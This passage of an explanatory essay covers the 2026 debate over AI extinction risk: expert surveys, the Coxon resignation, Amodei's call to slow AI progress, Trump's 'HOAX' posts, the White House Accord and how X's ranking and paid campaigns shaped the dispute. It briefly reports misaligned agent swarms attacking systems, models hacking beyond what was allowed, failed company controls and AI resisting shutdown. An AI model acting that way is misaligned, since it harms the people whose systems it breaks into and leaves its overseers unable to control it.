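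| Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

An anti-doomer and someone who warns of extinction could both find support here, mostly because "catastrophe" means different things. In the survey of 272 experts, a loss of more than $100 billion counts as a catastrophe. That is about five times what Americans reported losing to cybercrime in 2025, and it would be terrible but far short of extinction. About 90% of humanity might survive even the event in the last row.

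The last row is also the most informative about the dispute, because the same experts put the risk five times as high when they assume fast progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. A large part of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore be about how soon very capable AI arrives. Steps 2 and 3 still matter, since even in the rapid scenario the median expert thinks a catastrophe on this scale is unlikely.

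Experts change their minds slowly. In mid-2025, and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. About 74% stayed within a point of their first answer, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The same survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that one model had reached 3.1 hours.

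### Do those who warn answer their critics?

Some writers answer the other side thoroughly. The AI Futures Project quoted Narayanan and Kapoor at length and answered six of their claims in turn. Byrnes, Greenblatt and Marks each conceded something to Belrose and Pope before disagreeing with them, and Russell and Bengio kept debating LeCun for as long as he took part.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a long survey of the sceptics' objections, is a worse example. It says at the start that it sorts the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". It reasonably distinguishes denialists, who say there is no danger, from sceptics, who accept some danger and doubt its extent, but it sets out to refute both. It cites Rohin Shah, among others, for the view that there is plenty of time. Shah is an AI safety researcher who thought there was a 90% chance of things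 going well by default. That leaves a 10% chance of things going badly, the lower end of Amodei's estimate.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy have good replies to some of the older objections. One sceptic compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They quote the answer that people are already spending huge sums on the journey, so a better comparison is a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. In 2015, the computer scientist Michael Littman compared early safety research to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy replied that AI was already in use and that researchers had already published plenty of work on its safety. Littman's objection was stronger in 2015 than it is now.

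It is harder to find out what would change the minds of those who warn about AI risk. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, do revise their dates. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median date for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030, Lifland from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen from 2031 to 2033. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's timelines have since shortened slightly, and promises regular updates. Kokotajlo has also conceded, in a podcast discussion with Narayanan or Kapoor, that a forecast he wrote in 2021 was mostly wrong about AI's effects on society, though remarkably accurate about the technology.

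But these revisions are about when powerful AI will arrive, and they leave open whether it would turn against people. On that question, the concerned participants in the eight-week experiment said they would worry less if evaluators still hadn't found the dangerous capabilities by 2030, and many of their other cruxes were about progress in alignment research. The sceptics wanted to see AI seek power harmfully in the real world, or help to develop lethal technology. Because the two sides were waiting for different evidence, news that changed one side's view would often not change the other's.

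Among the anti-doomers, Narayanan and Kapoor have named two developments that would count against their view: strong AGI within a decade and recursive self-improvement. AI agents have arguably met the condition that LeCun set in 2019 for taking the debate seriously, but his conclusion hasn't changed. He might say that the agents don't invent strategies well enough to meet it, but he would then need to say what would qualify.

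### When is it reasonable not to reply?

A busy scientist may have good reasons to stay out of this debate. The sceptics in the eight-week experiment spent a median of 80 hours on it, and their median estimate moved by 0.02 percentage points. Anyone who expected that result could reasonably spend the time on something else. It is also reasonable to distrust a long argument about the distant future without being able to say where it goes wrong, just as one can reject a perpetual-motion machine without finding the faulty part.

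But physicists can reject those machines quickly because they conflict with a law tested for well over a century. No such law rules out a dangerous AI, and the median AI researcher in 2023 gave the danger a 5% chance. Silence is also harder to excuse from people who want governments to act on their opinion. Huang asked G20 governments to leave theoretical harms alone, and Sacks helped write American policy, so it is fair to expect both to give a reason.

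Declining to reply also doesn't justify certainty. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote an early objection from Ng, who said that the "future is so uncertain" that nobody can usefully consider such dangers, and that he would rather work on immediate, better-defined problems. That is a respectable reason for an engineer to do other work, but a poor basis for calling the danger "ridiculous", as he did in October 2026, because if the future is that uncertain, he can't know that it is safe.

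## How did the dispute enter party politics?

The Trump administration resisted AI regulation from its first week. Its early reasons were economic growth, competition with China and a dislike of "woke" technology, and had little to do with the risk of extinction. That risk became a partisan issue within about a week in September 2026.

### Resistance before September 2026

Trump returned to office in January 2025, revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight, and signed his own on 23 January. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) describes the new order's aim as American "dominance" in AI, with systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The AI Action Plan followed in July. Sacks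 and two other officials signed its foreword, which says "The AI race is America's to win" (reproduced in Chiang).

That year the administration also promised to make federal contractors' language models match its views on climate change, transgender identity and diversity programmes, according to Mother Jones. The administration called this truthfulness and neutrality. AI policy was therefore already part of the culture war before the White House needed a position on superintelligence.

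The government's actions were less consistent. Trump did not issue a fuller AI order until June 2026, more than 16 months after he revoked Biden's. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that around then the government temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models and the Pentagon tried to label the company a security risk. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that such interventions and the June order's voluntary checks together amount to licensing in practice. On 4 August the White House met the leading AI companies to clarify the rules for the most powerful models. It kept those rules private, which annoyed smaller developers, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

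### Coxon resigns, 8 September

Some politicians on the left were already seeking limits on AI when Jacob Coxon resigned. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had safety standards in place. ASCII.jp's *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ* (2026) reports the bill and describes Coxon as a 27-year-old British researcher who joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

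Coxon wrote on X that the people developing AI really did fear extinction within the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit to this fear in private. He said that OpenAI's staff had mostly not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it but thought they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He thought companies could still agree to slow down, especially after the Hugging Face attack, but that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes the posts at length.

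Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the fear. He said the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, for which the company did "not yet have a plan".

The posts are good evidence that some researchers hold this belief, but weaker evidence that it is true. They contained nothing partisan, but they reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Sanders cited them the next day in support of his bill, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Sacks and others suspected an organised campaign, but ASCII.jp found no independent evidence that a political group or donor had arranged the posts.

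### Amodei asks for a slower pace, 12 September

Four days later Anthropic's chief executive agreed with part of what his former employee had said. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a disaster would fall well short of extinction, but he expected the possible damage to grow as AI improved.

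Amodei also said he had seen little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about misalignment, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

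His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with permanent, employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

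Altman said he agreed and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. According to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*, Bloomberg had reported the day before the essay appeared that Altman told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down, but that he feared competitors would not coordinate. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

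Musk heavily qualified his endorsement. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's first reason, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

### Trump's "HOAX" posts, 14 September

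On 13 September, during a visit to Ireland, Trump described people who wanted to slow down AI as a negative force. The next day he posted repeatedly about AI on his social network, Truth Social, writing that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", and that the only guardrail it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said that only China was happy about it.

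He also phoned Huang, who was being interviewed on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, a conference run by the podcast that Sacks co-hosted. On speakerphone, he told thousands of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over". Vance and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, supported him, while Democrats called on Congress to act, according to *‘I am the Hoax Buster’* (Stan, 2026).

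Trump's posts criticise the people who make the extinction argument but don't address any of its five steps. He wrote that those who warn about AI and data centres are "the same people" who had warned about climate change, which he also called a hoax. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that he compared the AI warnings to "RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA", meaning the investigation into his 2016 campaign, and to both of his impeachments. Climate change is real, so it is a poor example of a false alarm. Even if an earlier warning had been false, that would be little evidence about whether people can control a superintelligence.

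Trump also claimed that Xi Jinping, China's leader, had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI, but he didn't say where Xi had announced it. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, condemned Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

### How a party cue works

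The comparison makes sense as an appeal to supporters, though. Few voters have a settled opinion on whether an AI would resist being switched off, and fewer could test that opinion, but most have opinions about Trump and the Russia investigation. When a party leader groups a new question with old ones, supporters can answer it by remembering which side they took before. Political scientists call this kind of signal a cue.

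The cue also makes it harder for Republicans to disagree. Before 14 September, a Republican who worried about superintelligence held an unusual opinion about technology, but afterwards they seemed to be siding with the people who had impeached the president. Trump's opponents receive the cue too, and some of them may become more confident that AI is dangerous because he denies it, although neither group has learned anything about AI.

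Trump's theory that the panic was manufactured came from his allies in Silicon Valley, according to Basu (2026) in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Sacks had been blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that, he said, included former Biden officials. In the week Coxon resigned, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the reaction was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the coming elections and the threat from open-source AI. Trump adopted these investors' suspicions about their competitors as his position and added his own grievances. Basu thinks Trump now regards the AI boom as his own achievement and therefore takes the warnings personally.

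A cue works best on questions that people know only from the news, but Trump attached this one to data centres, which many voters know from their own electricity bills. A Republican who objects to a nearby data centre may not like being told that the objection is part of a conspiracy. In polls published two days after the posts, majorities in both parties favoured limits on new data centres.

### The campaign against effective altruism

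That month officials and conservative media also attacked effective altruism, the movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. An X account belonging to the Pentagon's research and engineering office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and, separately, "No dooming". Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, runs the office. On Fox News he called the warnings about AI risk "a coordinated campaign to scare people" into decisions that would benefit "incumbents", and spoke of "death-cult-like philosophies".

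The New York Post called effective altruists "woke elitists" and said they believed in open borders and genderless pronouns. Its later story about Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covered his private life and barely discussed his work on AI. The activist Chris Rufo joked that no regulatory body with a "they/them" on it would make good decisions. Fred Turner, a Stanford professor of communication, told Mother Jones that mixing questions of sexual style into policy debate confuses the debate. It also gives readers who have never heard of misalignment a reason to dislike the people who worry about it.

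It is unclear who started the campaign. The New Republic says the Pentagon's post set off the feud, apparently unprompted, while Mother Jones begins its account with the New York Post. The Pentagon also had an older quarrel with Anthropic, so it had reasons of its own to attack a movement associated with the company.

Michael and Trump gave incompatible accounts of what the companies want. According to Michael, fear leads to rules that help established firms. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but if regulation would in fact ruin the companies, that is a reason to think the executives are sincere, since people rarely ask for rules that would ruin them just to sell a product.

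### Who doesn't fit a left–right account?

On 15 September, the day after the "HOAX" posts, Sanders and Steve Bannon headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington where speakers wanted a much tougher response to AI. Bannon was Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and pressed him to leave the Paris climate agreement, so he does not fit the description of "the same people" who warned about the climate. Common Dreams reported that Sanders told the forum Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both Democratic and Republican control.

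Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, posted a video that day demanding mandatory safeguards and testing. He said that AI "should not be a partisan issue", but in the same video he accused Trump of an "implicit deal" in which investors funded his return to office in exchange for a free hand on AI. A Republican who watched it would probably conclude that the issue was partisan.

The industry is divided as well. Musk, who spent heavily to elect Trump, endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. Two weeks later, he sat beside Trump at a White House meeting and predicted an "age of abundance". Sankar, who calls effective altruism a "doomsday cult", also attended.

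Effective altruism has critics on the left too, and their complaint is nearly the reverse of the New York Post's. The New Republic argues that the movement excuses great wealth and lets a self-appointed elite decide whose welfare counts most. Its example is a programme that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners find work. Mosquito nets cost $2 to $5 each, and 600 of them save a child's life, so the same money could save up to eight lives a week. On a strict calculation, the jobs programme is therefore a worse use of money and arguably a harmful one. This is a serious objection to a way of ranking charities, but neither it nor the Post's point about pronouns has any bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

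People who agree that AI needs restraint also want different laws. Sanders would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while Amodei has since called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". The people in the dispute therefore divide less neatly into left and right than Trump's framing implies.

### The White House Accord, 29 September

Two weeks after saying that he was a sufficient guardrail, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which lists several other guardrails. Musk signed for xAI, as did Amodei, Huang, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Brockman for their companies. Altman was presenting products at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’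 accord*.

The accord asks each company for "four layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. It borrows from Amodei's essay but leaves out the part about pace:

| | Amodei's essay | The accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside checks | Evaluators with permanent, employee-like access, who also report incidents | An independent auditor or evaluator, with no set level of access |
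| Checks inside the company | More work on safety and alignment | Controls on models, a team to test the controls, and a board committee |
| Between companies | Common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Regular meetings on standards and best practices |
| Between countries | Coordination with authoritarian governments where possible | Nothing |
| Legal force | Anthropic binds itself; governments should bind the others | Voluntary, though it "may make sense to codify" the steps later |

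Under the accord, companies promise to monitor the "alignment" of their models during training and after release, and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The wording clearly refers to the summer's incidents and covers the stage at which OpenAI's controls failed. But the accord sets no penalties and doesn't say what happens if an auditor finds that the controls aren't working.

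Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", whereas Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads Sacks's statement as a claim of mission accomplished. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

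The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said he was inaugurating an era of super intelligence. His science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition, according to Financial Express' *Trump renames AI to ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order makes the dispute harder to follow because the people who warn of extinction use "superintelligence" only for a future system, so a bill to ban superintelligence could now be mistaken for a bill to ban chatbots.

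### Talks with China

The administration argued against a slowdown by pointing to the race with China, yet it also began talking to China about AI safety. At a summit in September, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applauded the channel, which is a small part of his third step.

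Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

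This doesn't show that Trump has accepted the extinction argument. Several of his officials seem to fear hacking or a military accident while thinking that a machine takeover is fantasy. But a channel for reporting AI incidents is useful only if both governments expect some, and that expectation is hard to reconcile with his claim that everything bad about AI is a hoax.

In the November essay, Amodei also asked for legislation that would go well beyond the accord. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, pace development, and set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement. Johnson had called for voluntary commitments instead.

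## What do social media amplify?

Much of the September 2026 dispute happened on X (formerly Twitter), where Coxon announced his resignation, colleagues at Anthropic backed him, and the Pentagon's research office posted "No dooming". X's ranking software largely determined how much of this each user saw.

### How a ranked feed orders posts

X's "For You" feed is engagement-ranked, meaning it favours the posts a user is most likely to react to. For each post, the software estimates the chance that the user will like it, reply to it, share it or dismiss it, then multiplies each chance by a number of points and adds up the results. X publishes much of the code. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the December 2026 release by a user called Mick, gives 0.708 points for a like, 20 for a reply between people who follow each other, and −55.72 for "not interested".

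Suppose that one person posts a careful argument about extinction risk and another posts an insult. The reactions below are invented, but the points are Mick's. They assume 1,000 viewers who follow the author and whom the author follows back:

| Expected reactions | Careful argument | Insult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likes | 60 (42.5 points) | 40 (28.3 points) |
| Replies | 2 (40 points) | 30 (600 points) |
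| "Not interested" | 1 (−55.7 points) | 6 (−334.3 points) |
| Total | 26.8 | 294.0 |

The insult scores eleven times as high as the argument, although fewer people like it. The formula gives a furious reply as many points as a thoughtful one. But the insult would score lower than the argument if 11 viewers in 1,000 dismissed it instead of 6. X has also begun to label posts that try to attract replies, and says that a labelled post gets no points for its replies, which would lower the insult's score to −306. Mick thinks this rule is already active but couldn't confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code.

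The formula changes often. The deduction for "not interested" was 43.2 points in August. In July, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, admitted that the software had lacked data on which users follow each other. This made replies feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize", according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026).

Users can avoid most of this by reading posts in chronological order, though on X they have to select that option manually. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Twitter Thoughts For You* that he reads only a list of accounts he has chosen. He readily blocks people for being unpleasant but tries not to block them for disagreeing, since that would distort his view of the debate.

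### What have researchers measured?

In an audit published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's ranking software picked for each of 806 users with the newest posts from accounts that user followed. Among the political posts, 62% of the software's picks expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest posts, and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said the software's political picks made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer those picks to the newest posts. The data are from February 2023, and X has rewritten its ranking several times since.

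Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether hostile posts change people's feelings. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. It moved posts expressing hostility to the other party, or contempt for democracy, either up or down. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt a little over 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and users who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. Piccardi and colleagues compare a shift of this size to about three years of change in American attitudes.

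In a larger experiment with different results, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 US users to X's ranked feed or its time-ordered one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed moved to the right on several questions. For example, they became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress. But the switch had no significant effect on affective polarisation. The two experiments are compatible, because switching feeds changes many things at once, while the browser extension changed only the amount of hostility.

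All these researchers studied party politics, so applying their results to AI means assuming that AI researchers quarrel the way Republicans and Democrats do. That assumption became more reasonable after Trump's "HOAX" posts of 14 September, but it is still a guess.

### Coxon's 169 million views

Coxon posted seven messages on the evening of 8 September. By the morning of 13 September, the first had 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the software blogger paddo (2026). The table combines paddo's count of that message's views with figures from *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* (Kleine Zeitung, 2026).

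| Resignation post | Views |
| --- | --- |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | about 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, first 24 hours | over 90 million |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, by 13 September | 169 million |

These are views, and X can count the same person more than once. A view also doesn't mean that anyone read the post carefully, so Kleine Zeitung's later figure of 171 million readers is too high. About one view in 214 led to a like.

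Expertise doesn't explain the difference. Leike had led OpenAI's alignment work, while Coxon worked on pretraining and was almost unknown. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change.

Coxon told CNN that he and a friend had revised the thread several times, and he says he asked about ten people to share it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, shared it with his 50,000 followers within ten minutes. But even if all of them saw it, they would account for only 0.03% of the eventual views.

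paddo has a better explanation, which is that people inside the companies agreed. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10%, two other Anthropic researchers supported Coxon's account, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". Earlier resignations had met with silence from senior staff. Lichtenberg points to the political response, which was fast and came from both parties. Within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Both explanations are plausible, and so is the effect of the Hugging Face attack in July, but nobody can rerun September without Hubinger's reply to see what difference it made.

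X's December code contains a penalty, currently switched off, that would cut a post's score by 70% if it comes from a stranger and gets more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. X calls what the penalty targets "negativity". Coxon's first post had about 21 reposts per 100 likes, so X might have shown it to fewer people if the penalty had been on.

The first post is about 40 words long and gives no reason to expect extinction, a claim that came later in the thread. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four days later, described how a disaster could happen and what companies might do about it. Coxon's post arguably made politicians want a proposal, and the essay supplied one. The essay's readership can't be compared directly with a view count, but it probably had more influence on policy than the post, since the White House Accord borrowed several of its ideas.

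A view count also doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz reports that the pollster David Shor found AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Mowshowitz treats Coxon's resignation as the tipping point, but other AI news that month must account for some of the rise. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

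### LeCun's five sentences

On 22 November LeCun wrote on X that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to make open models illegal and keep himself in control. He compared this to the Ottoman Empire's ban on Arabic printing and called it "a new form of medieval obscurantism". NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) printed the full post, which is 71 words long and does not address whether an open-weight model could help someone do serious harm.

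NDTV needed many more than 71 words to check the post. Historians have questioned some accounts of the Ottoman ban, and a press in Aleppo was printing Arabic in 1706, two decades before the sultan licensed one in the capital. Amodei did warn the US Senate in July 2023 that an openly released model was "entirely out of your hands". But he also said that open-source AI was good for most fields of science, and that the open models of the time carried fairly limited risks. In July 2026 he said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. That statement doesn't prove what he wants privately, but it is evidence against LeCun's claim that Amodei has "always" been trying to make them illegal.

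LeCun had already used the phrase in June, on stage at the VivaTech fair in Paris, where he had time to give a reason. He argued that today's AI mainly gives people easier access to human knowledge, so blocking it as too dangerous is obscurantism. One objection is that a model which finds new security flaws does more than look things up. But Xataka's Spanish report on the event, *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*, also put the medieval line in its headline, so many readers of the two reports will remember the same phrase, whether or not an argument came with it. LeCun applied it in June to anyone who would block a tool as too dangerous, but by November he was using it about one man's motives.

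Press coverage of this kind is now routine. In 2025 someone on Threads, Meta's rival to X, asked LeCun whether Amodei was a "doomer" or a hype merchant. LeCun answered that Amodei was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", and The Decoder reported the reply in *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. In April 2026 LeCun posted about job losses and named five economists for readers to consult instead of AI scientists. Financial Express' *AI Guru Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s Dario Amodei ‘deluded’* took its headline from a follow-up reply, where LeCun said that people like Amodei were "deluded or biased by their vested interests". The insult made a livelier headline than the list of economists, though the list was more useful to readers.

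The press also loses context when it passes on reactions to a post. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026), a report by the Turkish state broadcaster, quotes several people who responded to Coxon. It identifies one of them, a former US presidential candidate, as "a user named Andrew Yang".

Podcasts give speakers more time, but the hosts often agree with each other. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, spent much of its first episode after Coxon's post presenting the reaction as an orchestrated campaign. Two of the show's four regular hosts sit on the president's science council, and people were suggesting a third, Chamath Palihapitiya, as the next AI czar. The show therefore reaches the White House more easily than most of its critics do. In *Trump and the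 AI Safety Vibe Shift*, the podcast host Shapira and the writer Robert Wright respond to a later All-In episode, and one segment is titled "The All-In Echo Chamber". Someone who listens to only one of these shows hears the other side's case mostly from people who reject it.

### Who pays for the posts?

The best-documented paid campaigns come from the industry's side. The journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED in May 2026 that Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to the political fund Leading the Future, had hired agencies to recruit influencers, and that the agencies had offered her the work too. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes two phases. In the first, lifestyle creators praised American AI in posts about family routines or productivity. In the second, agencies supplied scripts about the threat from China, and some creators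 refused to take part. The going rate was $5,000 per TikTok video, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. One creator with 1.4 million followers labelled a post as an advertisement without naming the advertiser. The post was later edited to name Build American AI, as The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* found.

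A second investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, found more than 80 influencers on X whose shortened links passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to a right-wing marketing firm called Urban Legend. The firm pays creators by the click or sign-up. At least two dozen of its campaigns concerned AI, and only three of the articles they promoted were cautious about it. Most of the posts didn't disclose any payment. The tracking links are good evidence that the influencers were working for the firm, but they don't show who hired it. One post named Build American AI, and other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to a group linked to Sacks. Urban Legend declined to comment.

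Most of this material is pro-industry and doesn't answer the extinction argument. Some articles attack "AI doomers", but the usual subjects are China, chip sales and "woke" AI companies.

Two X accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "Jonathan Doomer", began posting about AI on the same day in October 2025 and spent their time arguing with each other. *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, linked both to the network around Leading the Future. "Jonathan Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before the attack on Altman's home. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, some of the violent language blamed on people who warn of extinction came from their opponents.

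People who warn about AI pay for publicity too. Irreplaceable, a campaign that launched on 28 August, pays organisers $2,000 a week to arrange student walkouts, form political partnerships and run a programme for online creators. It names no donors, and one of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*. The day before the launch, the founder of an AI safety fellowship announced 14 new "AI Safety Communicators". The Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator also funds creators who cover AI's risks. On his own show, Shapira asks viewers for tax-deductible donations, for example in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH* (2026).

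Paying a parenting influencer to read a script is different from funding a show whose host already holds a view, because the influencer's followers have no reason to expect a political message. A campaign that hides its donors is harder to defend, whichever side runs it. It also matters who did the investigating, because Model Republic has ties to the Midas Project, an industry watchdog where Johnston works, and Protos is openly hostile to effective altruism.

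### Was the September alarm a "psyop"?

According to Basu, Sacks and his co-hosts put forward the theory that the reaction to Coxon was a "psyop", but some people on the other side of politics were suspicious too. *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) describes a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic".

The release of Coxon's thread involved some coordination. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three AI-policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo regards this as an ordinary press embargo, which anyone leaving a company with a message might arrange.

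On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that it had obtained an email in which a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. It also cited two people with direct knowledge who said the firm was working with him. That same day Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, and he answered "Not at all", according to *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), an account of the report by the conservative site RedState. He made a narrower denial to the Washington Post, saying he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it.

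The email is from the day after the post, so it doesn't contradict what he told the Post. It is much harder to reconcile with his answer to Fox, unless the firm acted without his knowledge. Pirate Wires also said the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to run alongside Coxon's announcement. If that is true, the firm probably knew about the announcement beforehand. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

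DEY.'s clients include Yudkowsky, which fits the theory of a campaign by people who warn of extinction. But Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reports that they have also included Gebru, who thinks such warnings are a diversion. It also points out the Pirate Wires report doesn't show that anyone made the warnings up.

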